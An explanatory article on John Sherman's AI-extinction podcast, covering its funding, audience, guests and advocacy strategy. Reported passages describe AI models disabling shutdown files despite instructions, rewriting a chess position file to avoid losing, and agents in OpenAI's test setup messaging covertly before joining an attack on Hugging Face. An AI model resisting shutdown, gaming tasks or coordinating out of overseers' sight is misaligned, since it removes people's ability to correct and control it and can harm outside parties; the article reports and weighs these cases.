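# John Sherman's For Humanity podcast and its call for public action on AI extinction risk

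## The show, its host and the organisation behind it

*For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast* is an American interview show about the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill all or nearly all humans. People in the field call this AI extinction risk, existential risk or x-risk. John Sherman, a former television journalist, launched the show in October 2023 and still hosts it. He makes it for people with no technical background. GuardRailNow, a small Baltimore nonprofit, produces the show as part of the AI Risk Network, a group of podcasts and videos.

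The show's argument relies on public warnings from the heads of AI companies and prominent scientists that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, also signed. Sherman links to the statement as the "22 Word Statement" in the episode notes for the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*.

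The signatories gave no probability or date, but Sherman gives a time frame. In the notes to his first episode he wrote that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill all humans in as little as two to ten years, and for much of the following year he shortened that to two. The description on an October 2026 listing of the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* returns to two to ten years, in almost the same words as in 2023, although three years have passed. The best-known number from a company head is Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI development "ends really, really badly", which covers a good deal more than extinction.

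### Why some experts expect the worst

The worry starts with how companies build these systems. Engineers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour as they would for an ordinary program. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output scores well on whatever the trainers measure. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to tell reliably what the system is aiming at (the interpretability problem), and nobody has a method that guarantees its aims match what people want (the alignment problem). Sherman devoted his second and third episodes to these gaps. In a weak system they cause errors that people can notice and correct, but they could be fatal in a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off,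 and a system that outthinks its overseers would probably find a way around them.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research and once worked at Anthropic, described an experiment on AI models to Sherman in June 2026, according to the Apple Podcasts page for the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. His team gave models maths problems to solve on a virtual computer, which received notice of a shutdown partway through. Models looked for the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so that they could finish the task. When the researchers explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown even if work remained, they still disabled it a meaningful share of the time.

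A larger case came that summer, outside any shutdown experiment. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how roughly 1,200 AI agents, running inside OpenAI's own testing setup, found an unsanctioned way to message one another. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the AI Risk Network's summary of the investigation, OpenAI flagged the activity six days after it had stopped.

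Both cases support the premise that developers cannot reliably control what they build, but they are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. Ladish told Sherman that current models do not yet seem to have strong long-term goals, and extinction requires a far more capable system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival.

Many informed people reject that last step. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued against the extinction thesis alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Sherman built his sixth episode around that debate and renamed the two sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". Critics cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) think such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. Jim VandeHei, co-founder of the news site Axios, told Sherman in September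 2026 that he did not think AI was more likely than not to kill him. Sherman's own P(doom), his estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, was then around 70 percent, down from a high of 85.

The idea has nonetheless become more prominent in official discussion since Sherman began. The international research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Palfrey (2026) reported in *Holding up more voices in this big week* that, on 12 September 2026, the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that frontier AI development should slow. He took their words "with a very big grain of salt" because nothing had yet changed.

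### From television news to extinction

Sherman came to AI risk from outside the field. He was a television news reporter who won a Peabody Award at 29, as well as a duPont-Columbia Award, a national Emmy and a national Edward R. Murrow Award. He then ran Storyfarm, a commercial video production company.

Sherman became alarmed about AI after reading an article that *Time* published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI safety for more than twenty years, argued that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that everyone dies. A friend of Sherman's, writing for Brockel Press on 1 November 2023, quoted him as saying the piece "changed my perspective on everything". In the same post, Sherman described himself as an optimist and "a lover of technology", which makes his change of mind more striking,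 though this is his own account.

Sherman released a trailer on 25 October 2023 and the first full episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. The earliest episodes relied on recorded material from researchers, which Sherman explained. By late November he had his first long interview, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Yampolskiy agreed to appear when the show was still unknown, and he returned for a third time in September 2026.

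Sherman traded on his reporting career, but wrote in the early notes, "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." By October 2024 he was calling the show a long public service announcement. That is probably the most accurate of the three descriptions, because he had settled on the message before he booked the guests. He does book people who disagree with him, including Jad Tarifi, whose company, Integral AI, hopes for trillions of robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

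For its first year, the show was close to a side project of Sherman's company, Storyfarm. In October 2024 the show notes still gave Storyfarm's address as the website. Around the end of that year, the title changed from "An AI Safety Podcast" to "An AI Risk Podcast". In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman as director of public engagement. CAIS announced in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* that he would launch a network of new podcasts with its support. CAIS later dismissed him, and the network went ahead under GuardRailNow.

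### The AI Risk Network

GuardRailNow is a 501(c)(3), a US charity that pays no income tax on its donations. It describes its work as public campaigning to prevent AI extinction risk. Sherman is its executive director. The network names five other people: a project manager, an operations manager, a YouTube specialist, a writer and a video editor.

On 16 July 2025 Sherman's team turned the *For Humanity* YouTube channel into the AI Risk Network channel, so that the new shows would start with the old show's subscribers. In its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, the network had announced five podcasts for that summer, including *For Humanity*, aimed at making extinction risk "kitchen-table conversation on every street in America".

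*Warning Shots*, the AI Risk Network's weekly recap of AI news, is the one sister show that has clearly lasted. It had reached its 58th edition by September 2026. Sherman presents it with Michael Zafiris and Liron Shapira, who also runs the debate show *Doom Debates*.

In *Last Laugh*, Sherman and comedians joke about the end of the world. The AI Risk Network released the show's fourth episode on 24 October 2025. In *Am I?*, researchers discuss whether AI systems might be conscious. *Unsafe Mode* was meant for parents. In the AI Risk Network's recruitment notice, *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, Sherman's team asked for a volunteer parent "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk" to record an hour's conversation every two weeks, with equipment and editing supplied. It is unclear whether any of the three shows was still publishing in late 2026.

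*For Humanity* was still releasing episodes in September 2026. The October 2026 listing has 141 items, the newest from 25 September, but this includes trailers of a minute or two. Sherman's own numbering had reached 91 on 29 August, and three more episodes followed in September, which makes about 94. The network calls the show weekly, but through the spring of 2026 it came out roughly every two weeks. Its subject has widened. The show is still described as "solely about the threat of human extinction", but two of the four episodes from late August and September dealt with fire hazards and water use at data centres.

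### Who pays

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where small projects ask for grants, the AI Risk Network reported $198,728 received to date. CAIS gave $160,000 of it, about 80 percent. Louis Berman gave $25,000, and private donors gave the remaining $14,000 or so. Sherman also called Berman a board member in notes from March 2026. Berman has lobbied with PauseAI, and in the spring of 2025 the show's notes included an appeal, in capitals, for listeners to buy his book.

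When a commenter asked how extra money would be used, Lindsay Langenhoven, a member of the network's staff, said that total costs were about $50,000 a month and that donations would go towards salaries and advertising. At that rate, all the money the network had received would cover four months, and the money excluding the CAIS grant would cover about three weeks.

No later grant of comparable size is publicly known. GuardRailNow's fundraiser on the donation site Every.org had raised $12,233, enough to cover about a week of costs, against a goal of $300,000. A second page for the same appeal, Sherman's *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, showed only $250, and neither page explains the difference. Sherman has also asked listeners for monthly gifts of between $1 and $100, taken at least one sponsor, and sold paid subscriptions to the network's newsletter, but he has not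 published the income from any of these. The network was still releasing episodes in September 2026, so either it received new money or its monthly costs fell.

In March 2025 Sherman interviewed Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency from a single donor in 2021. On air, Sherman asked why the institute was not spending the money, then asked for $10 million, which he said would let him make extinction risk a dinner-table subject across America in six months. The network's reported receipts are about 2 percent of that amount.

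### How many people watch

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety said the show had over 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months. Two months later the notice for *Unsafe Mode* promised its hosts "more than 200k" subscribers, the most recent figure available. Both figures are round and come from interested parties. If they are accurate, the channel gained about 8,000 subscribers a month for 18 months and then about 25,000 a month.

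Other audience figures are much smaller. A November 2024 interview with Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, had 3,893 YouTube views within about a week of upload, according to its notes. On the podcast app Castbox, the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* had 21 subscribers and 161 plays in March 2026. On Apple Podcasts it had nine ratings by June 2026, averaging 4.4 out of 5. Castbox is a minor app and most listeners never rate anything, so these figures don't measure the whole audience, but they suggest that few people follow the audio version and that the show's claim to a mass audience depends on YouTube.

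A commenter on the Manifund page noticed videos with "tons of views" and very few likes, which raised the question of whether the views had been bought. Other channels the commenter followed had about twenty times as many likes per view. Langenhoven replied that likes are optional and vary widely, and that the network had "recently prioritized reach", especially since the change of name. She neither confirmed nor denied paying for views, but her earlier answer about costs had listed advertising as an expense.

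Paying YouTube to promote a video is legal and common, unlike buying fake traffic, and there is no evidence of fake traffic here. But promotion changes what a view count measures. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, put the price of a promoted view at about three cents, for some 15 seconds of attention. At that price, $10,000 buys roughly 330,000 views. A video maker who replied to their article said, as a rule of thumb for spotting promotion, that 50 likes on 20,000 views is 20 to 40 times fewer than a video would get if people found it by themselves. He was not writing about Sherman's channel, but the Manifund commenter had described a gap of about the same size there, so paid promotion is the most likely explanation.

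Chen and Abramovitch prefer to count minutes watched, weighted by who is watching and by how well the video conveys a message worth hearing. Even the unweighted minutes are hard for outsiders to estimate. The Leahy interview runs for two hours and 25 minutes and has 3,893 views. If viewers watched a third of it on average, as Chen and Abramovitch assume for most channels, the total is about 186,000 minutes. If they watched 12 percent, the figure the video maker reported for his most popular podcasts, it is about 68,000. Only the channel's owner can see which total is closer, and the network has not published its watch times. Subscriber counts are an even vaguer measure, since subscribing is free and people rarely unsubscribe.

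The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by April 2026 other AI safety advocates were trying to reach the public by approaching creators who already had large followings, including the hosts of the science channel Veritasium. Veritasium has more than 20 million subscribers, about a hundred times as many as the AI Risk Network had at its launch.

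## How the show presents extinction risk to parents and ordinary people

Sherman has made much the same argument since 2023. He says the people building AI admit that it could kill everyone, and that they do not understand what they are building and cannot control it. He also argues that nobody gave them permission to take such a risk with other people's children, so the public must hear about it and have a say. Unlike the first two claims, which are factual, the claim about permission is moral, and Sherman presses it hardest when he talks to parents.

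The clearest example is episode 7, "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", from 14 December 2023. After six episodes built around experts, Sherman wanted to know what "regular moms" thought. In the episode notes, published by the AI Risk Network, he wrote that "tech dudes" in their thirties believe they have "our authorization to toy with killing our children", and those children's unborn children, but that they "do not have this authorization".

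A listener can agree with that last sentence without having an opinion about neural networks. Mothers have as much right as any computer scientist to object when somebody endangers their children. But the strength of the objection depends a good deal on how big the danger is, and mothers have no special knowledge of that.

### Where the argument is open to dispute

Some of the makers also admit the danger outside the 2023 statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and says the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. But Sherman's early notes called "the end of all life on earth" the "probable outcome", which implies much higher odds than Hubinger's figure or Amodei's 10 to 25 percent.

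AI researchers as a group also sound less worried than Sherman's phrase "the makers of AI" implies. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of the researchers surveyed named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11 percent named malicious use. But someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud next year, so this is limited evidence against Sherman. A survey of 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* supports Sherman's concern. The experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, though a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

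Sherman also overstated how little people understand AI systems. His 2023 notes state that "no one has any clue" how they work inside. Ladish, the Palisade researcher, told him in June 2026 that interpretability had made real progress, according to the AI Risk Network. Researchers can now detect that a model is considering whether it is being tested, even when it doesn't mention this. Ladish then described a newer blind spot. AI agents write hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no human reads, so developers check less of what models produce than they did in 2023. Ladish does not read what his own agents produce either.

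Sherman still has to explain why an uncontrolled AI would kill people. Researchers usually point to the advantages to an AI of having resources and staying switched on, but Sherman prefers to talk about curiosity. In April 2026 he asked Daniel Roher, the Oscar-nominated director of the documentary *The Apocaloptimist*, why a system a million times smarter than people would tolerate their control if curiosity is at the core of intelligence. Roher asked whether something that smart couldn't just as well become a benevolent guide.

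The objection is fair against the curiosity version, which gives no reason to expect an AI to be hostile rather than kind. It is weaker against the researchers' version, in which the system needs no feelings about people to cause harm. Sherman has chosen the version that is easier to picture but also easier to rebut.

He got a similar response from Elena Schlossberg, a Virginia campaigner against data centres, who had never heard the case laid out this way. She accepted that the danger was real but rejected part of Sherman's explanation. She doubted that AI would become self-aware, but thought it could make a mistake large and fast enough to end humanity. She compared the danger to *WarGames*, the film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than *Terminator*.

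Hardly anyone claims that the public gave permission. Ladish, who is much more measured than Sherman, also said that a handful of companies were taking enormous risks for everyone else and that almost no one had signed up for it. People disagree about what that lack of permission implies. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear power. He blames the fear of nuclear power for millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. If he is right, slowing AI would also harm people who never agreed to it.

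That doesn't defeat the objection, but it makes its strength depend on how large the risk is, so the moral claim isn't enough if the factual claims are wrong. Few parents would accept a one in ten chance of their child's death in exchange for better software, but if the chance were one in a billion, the same demand for consent would rule out most new technology.

In September 2026, Sherman asked about 40 people at an advertising industry panel, all of whom used AI every day, whether they would throw the technology "back in the river" and return to life before it. According to the AI Risk Network, Sherman said nearly every hand went up. VandeHei, the Axios co-founder, was not surprised. He thought most people mainly hear that AI might take their jobs or threaten humanity, and do not notice how it has already improved their lives. A show of hands in one room, a day after alarming news, is poor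 evidence of what the public wants, but it does suggest that people can use AI every day without agreeing to it.

Sherman also assumes that the public does not yet know about the risk. He and Roher discussed polling in which roughly 80 percent of people agreed about the risk but felt powerless, which would make ignorance a smaller problem than powerlessness. Poll results depend heavily on the question, however. A Gallup poll from October 2025 found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but people can want such rules without expecting AI to kill them. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a survey by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who found that extreme pessimism was not the norm in a representative online sample of Americans.

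### Children, labels and facts

In January 2025 Sherman talked on the show to Tara Steele, director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance, about deepfakes as well as extinction. In April he interviewed a seventh grader who was worried about AI, an award-winning student author, together with the boy's mother and teacher. In September three members of the Young People's Alliance told the AI Risk Network how AI was affecting school, job applications and friendship.

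Some experimental evidence supports presenting AI risk through an individual person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The result applies less well to extinction than to deepfakes, because extinction has no victims to interview and a worried child is not quite a victim. A seventh grader's fear is also not evidence of how likely extinction is.

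Sherman nevertheless described his early episodes as a string of "existing facts". In the notes to episode 6, on the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, he followed his line about being neither journalism nor opinion by suggesting that people call it facts and analysis. That episode called Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio "Team Save Us" and their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, "Team Kill Us". Sherman told readers that he had invented the names and that the debate itself used pro and con. But LeCun and Mitchell doubted that AI threatens extinction, which is very different from being willing to let people die. The labels presented a disagreement about evidence as a moral failing, which is opinion by any ordinary standard.

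The written notes have become more careful since then. The September 2026 notes list sources and mark which figures are a guest's own estimates. They also discuss a claim by Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, that escaped AI agents had planted self-replicating code "all over the internet". The claim would have suited the network's case well, but the network told readers that later reporting had not backed it up.

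### What the guests add

The show relies on researchers for its authority. In October 2025, Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, told Sherman about a conversation with the head of a major AI company. Russell said the executive's best hope for a good future was a "Chernobyl-scale AI disaster", because nothing smaller would alert the world in time. The story is a striking example of an AI maker admitting the danger, but it is second-hand and the executive is unnamed.

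On the show, Ladish described experiments that other people can check. Before the shutdown tests, his team had AI models play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Facing defeat, the models found the file that stored the position of the pieces and rewrote it in their own favour. Ladish presented such results as measurements and did not call them catastrophic, but he was concerned that the companies building these models expect AI to run much of the economy.

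In September 2026, Yampolskiy said that people argue about whether they like "AI" as if one person were picturing a puppy and the other a pitbull. He proposed calling narrow systems "tools" and general systems smarter than people "agents". A tool might remove noise from a recording, and somebody could check that it does only that. He thinks nobody can verify agents, and he wants to promote tools and ban superintelligent agents. Sherman objected that narrow tools can become more general as they improve. Yampolskiy conceded this, but said the change would be easier to catch. If his self-driving car began to play chess and talk philosophy, he said, he could go back to an earlier version.

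This may be the most useful thing any guest has given Sherman's audience, since it lets a parent oppose superintelligence without giving up medical research or a satnav. It is less useful as a rule for companies, which profit from making tools more general. Somebody would have to decide when a product had become too general and then make the company reverse the change.

Listeners who distrust campaigners may take the subject more seriously from a journalist. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, appeared in May 2025 to discuss what the public still misunderstood about AGI. VandeHei, who has covered Washington for nearly thirty years, wanted an independent body of experts that could review the most advanced models before release and block any dangerous ones. He said most of the laboratory leaders he had spoken to privately agreed with the idea. He also estimated that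 only 2 to 5 percent of members of Congress understood AI well enough.

VandeHei did not share Sherman's view of the odds. He attributed this partly to his temperament as an entrepreneur who tends to see the bright side. He also thinks people underestimate how well they adapt under pressure, and cited the Civil War and Cold War arms control as cases in which the country began unprepared and came through. Sherman answered that luck had also played a large part. This is a good answer, because only people who survive a danger can later cite it as grounds for confidence.

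### Sherman's own odds

Sherman told Roher in April 2026 that his P(doom) was 75 to 80 percent, on a timeline of two to five years. He told Roher that he was still in the best mental state of his life, and described walking around Baltimore Harbor with more appreciation than ever. By September his P(doom) was about 70 percent, down from a high of 85.

These are personal judgements. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability, and well-informed people looking at similar evidence disagree enormously. What Sherman is estimating also shifts a little, from catastrophic outcomes in April to AI causing his own death in September. His estimate fell to 70 percent in the week when a researcher's resignation had put extinction in the news, so it probably reflects his hopes for a public response as well as his view of the technology. The 70 percent figure is still roughly three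 to seven times Amodei's estimate, so although Sherman relies on the makers' warnings to show that the danger is real, he needs other grounds for believing that disaster is likely.

### Does talk of extinction move people?

Several of Sherman's guests have told him that extinction may be the wrong issue to lead with. Jacob Ward, a journalist and author of *The Loop*, argued in December 2025 that talking only about extinction alienates the public and weakens the cause. He himself worried that convenient AI would erode people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI Global, discussed lost jobs and harm to young people as possible "on-ramps" to concern about extinction. In March 2026 Sherman debated the question in Brussels with Max Winga of ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators on extinction risk.

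Later that month, in episode 82, Sherman heard from Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and public relations professionals who work on AI risk. Trippenbach advised him to say different things to different audiences. He said that searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide had overtaken searches about AI and extinction, and that "this isn't fair" might work better as a message than "we're all going to die".

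Trippenbach and his colleagues had tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. Seismic's business is targeted messaging, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

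*Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, a larger British experiment by Social Change Lab, had much the same result. The Lab, which researches protest movements, had asked for $52,750 on the funding site Manifund to study why public concern about AI so rarely turns into action. In that appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it named the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among the funders of its wider work. It originally planned to test eight versions of the message with about 1,600 participants in Britain and the United States.

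The finished study was British only and larger. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. It had registered its design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The scores on its mobilisation index included these:

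| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scale appears to be relative, with the strongest message set at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) instead report, as the main finding, that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. Both accounts can be right if people worry most about one harm but are readiest to act on another.

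In *AI Panic*, a newsletter critical of AI "doomers", Weiss-Blatt took the study as proof that years of extinction warnings had failed. Ng also welcomed the result but disliked the research, because he objects to organisations surveying people to find out what will turn them against AI. He wrote that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

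That is close to the best argument for speaking plainly. Sherman fears extinction, and listeners who came for water bills could reasonably feel misled if they later learned his real worry. The remedies also differ, because a company can recycle its water and protect children from its chatbots while it continues to build superintelligence. The forum post favours starting with nearer harms, but concedes that nobody has yet shown that laws against them will lead to control of the most advanced systems.

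Talking plainly about extinction does not seem to distract people from other worries. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that reading about existential threats made people more afraid of them, but participants remained much more concerned about present problems such as bias and job losses. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79 percent of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of reading. Politicians may be even more receptive. Three full-time ControlAI staff persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures, using a message about extinction.

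None of this shows that extinction is a good opening for a parent with no interest in AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which covered American audiences, offers the most practical compromise. The story that worked with men and women across the political divide began with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, followed by catastrophe and AI itself as a threat, and ended with specific regulations. This order keeps extinction in the story but introduces it late. Sherman's complaint about permission would fit at any point, because it is a version of "this isn't fair".

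After all these tests, in the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. VandeHei told Sherman he had seen more activity from lawmakers in 24 hours than in all the time since AI arrived, though he doubted that new laws would follow that year.

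An extinction warning can therefore reach a mass audience, but the message was not new. Fortune counted at least four earlier safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from the leading laboratories since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one thing that set Coxon's resignation apart. The Hugging Face attack had also given people a recent example of AI agents getting out of control. Message tests mostly compare wording and can easily miss the effect of an insider who quits at the right moment. Sherman can report such a resignation and explain it to parents, but he cannot make one happen. The surge is also evidence of attention, whereas the British experiment measured willingness to act, so warning of extinction could still be a poor way to get a worried parent to do anything.

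## What listeners are asked to do, and whether it works

From the start, Sherman promised listeners something to do. In the notes to the October 2023 trailer, according to the AI Risk Network, he called the show "your wake-up call, and a real-time, unfolding plan of action". The first episodes contained little of that plan, and the closest they came to an instruction was a link to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. By August 2024 Sherman was making specific requests in the notes, and these have changed considerably since.

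| Date | Request to listeners |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Give money; join PauseAI and its weekly online chat |
| September 2024 | Use PauseAI's guide to organise in their own community |
| October 2024 | Come to a Thursday-night video call with other listeners; join Stop AI |
| December 2024 | Give monthly; support PauseAI and Stop AI |
| September 2025 | Demand AI safety laws through a page on CAIS's website |
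| August 2026 | Ask the local fire marshal about battery fires |
| September 2026 | Send the episode to someone who says they "like AI" and ask which kind they mean |

Most of the 2024 requests sent listeners to a group that would give them a task. Listeners can carry out the two 2026 requests alone in a few minutes. That probably suits an audience of busy parents, but forwarding an episode to a friend puts no pressure on a lawmaker unless the friend does something more. Sherman treats conversation as a form of action, and as early as November 2023 he and Yampolskiy discussed how to talk to children about extinction. PauseAI has a stricter idea of conversation. In *Take action*, its list of things to do, it tells supporters to answer people's questions "and get them to act".

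Sherman has also interviewed people who did far more, including two hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in September 2025. They wanted the company to commit publicly to slowing down. He did not ask listeners to copy them. In its notes, the AI Risk Network instead directed people to the CAIS page, which it described in one place as a way to demand safety laws and in another as a petition for a pause. Those are different requests, since a government can regulate AI companies without stopping them.

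### Where the show sends its listeners

PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma, who runs a Dutch software firm, organises volunteers in many countries and wants governments to agree on a pause by treaty. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, also wants a treaty. According to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, the group also campaigns for federal and state safeguards. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, has described its particular contribution as persuading members of Congress that international coordination is possible. De Simone sees this as an answer to the argument that America must build AGI before China does. The two groups therefore have similar aims and differ more in whom they lobby.

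Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group more radical than PauseAI, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In the notes of late 2024 and early 2025, Sherman listed PauseAI and Stop AI one under the other, each with the word "support", and didn't explain the difference. An explanation would have helped listeners, because PauseAI organizes lawful marches and letters, while joining Stop AI's protests may lead to a criminal charge.

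ControlAI depends less on volunteers. It has an online tool for contacting legislators, but its own staff also brief them directly.

The closest personal link between the show and PauseAI is Louis Berman, a technology entrepreneur and PauseAI volunteer. He is also a donor and board member, and describes himself on Manifund as a co-founder of Dads Against AGI, the organisation named on the show's Manifund appeal. In December 2024 Sherman, Berman and De Simone went to Washington together to lobby House and Senate staff, and Sherman made an episode about the trip.

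Berman and Sherman had also worked together on PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a plan to send a parcel to every member of Congress, every governor and the president's cabinet. Berman led the project and pledged $10,000, and Sherman was responsible for content. Each parcel was to hold a hand-signed letter, two books by Berman, a booklet of ideas for laws, a postcard of facts, and a T-shirt and cap. A volunteer from the politician's constituency would send it. The budget was $50,000 for 800 parcels, including 200 for news outlets, or about $62 each.

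The team did not expect the plan to lead directly to any laws, and called the kit a conversation starter. They wrote that PauseAI "hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying". Its volunteers had met dozens of politicians, but no government had adopted its proposal. The team blamed the message, which they called a "tough, tough sell". Sherman was telling his listeners to support PauseAI in the same weeks, so he knew he was recruiting for a method that had not yet worked.

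### One evening's lobbying

PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* shows what a supporter of PauseAI US does. The workshop takes place in a study room at the public library in Tempe, Arizona, and participants need only a phone. They open a web page about either an AI treaty or a Risk Evaluation Act and type in their details, and the software finds their two senators and their representative.

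The email tool produces a message, which the supporter can edit before pressing "Send message". For calls, the supporter presses "Call" and the system rings their phone, then connects them to each of the three Washington offices in turn. They press the star key between calls instead of hanging up. The page supplies a script. In the evening, Eastern time, every call goes to voicemail, so supporters don't have to argue with staff. Anyone who stumbles can wait in silence and then press 4 to record the message again.

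The Phoenix organisers call lobbying "a numbers game". They think a personal touch helps but the total number of calls and emails matters more than the exact words, so they recommend making contact every week or month. In PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, De Simone puts more weight on meetings. He tells constituents to allow four to six weeks to get an appointment, usually half an hour with a staff member. He advises them to describe the problem, explain how it affects them and ask for something specific, such as support for a bill. His sample story, about a parent frightened for a child's future, is very close to Sherman's own pitch.

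The numbers are small so far. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. 5,000 contacts would be an average of about nine for each of the 535 members of Congress. If the group counts each office separately, a supporter who phones and emails their representative and both senators produces six contacts, and about 830 people could account for the total by doing this once.

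### "Nothing is working"

Sherman confronted this problem at PauseCon, a conference for PauseAI volunteers, in Brussels in February 2026. Berman and the filmmaker Beau Kershaw went with him. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the volunteer Didier Coeurnelle initiated and funded the event after the first PauseCon, in London, which drew around 60 people. The Brussels conference ended on 23 February with a session inside the European Parliament and an hour-long protest outside it. The protesters wanted the European Union to open negotiations for a global treaty to pause frontier AI, as PauseAI's *Brussels EP Protest 2026* explains. Stuart Russell also addressed members of the parliament around that time. He told them that history might record the race to superintelligence as government's biggest ever moral failure, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic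 risks of artificial intelligence*.

Sherman was much less pleased with the movement's progress. In the notes to his episode about the trip, The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026), he concluded that nothing was working fast enough or at the scale required. He wrote that some 80 percent of the public agreed with the movement, yet "almost nobody is actually showing up". He had asked Elmore about nearly the same gap in the autumn of 2024, citing polls in which 60 to 80 percent of people opposed building superintelligence. She thought the movement was still small because of its origins.

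A simpler explanation is that agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and requires no commitment. Many people who agree have never thought about the subject and won't think about it again that week. Sherman's figure of 80 percent is best read as a sign that few people would object to a pause. Organisers can learn very little from it about how many would give up a Saturday to campaign for one.

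The episode centred on a live debate between Sherman and Max Winga of ControlAI about whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or begin with harms that people already feel. The case for directness is that it is more honest about what the campaigners fear, and that recruits are less likely to leave once a company fixes some lesser harm. The case for starting elsewhere is that the direct message had not drawn enough people to fill a large square, while people were already turning out over electricity bills and jobs. The notes describe both positions without attributing either to a speaker. Winga very probably argued for directness, since ControlAI lobbies on extinction and Sherman had spent months in 2024 recommending Winga's speech "A Stark Warning About Extinction". Sherman's interest in data centres and "financial pain as a strategy" puts him nearer the other side.

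He also told an audience of treaty campaigners that laws and treaties alone would not save them. He wanted to make unsafe AI bad for business. In January he had discussed the idea with Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation. Sparber said that powerful industries delay rules, weaken enforcement and win over their regulators, and that AI companies were doing the same. He preferred to frighten company boards with liability, nervous investors, independent safety standards and local resistance.

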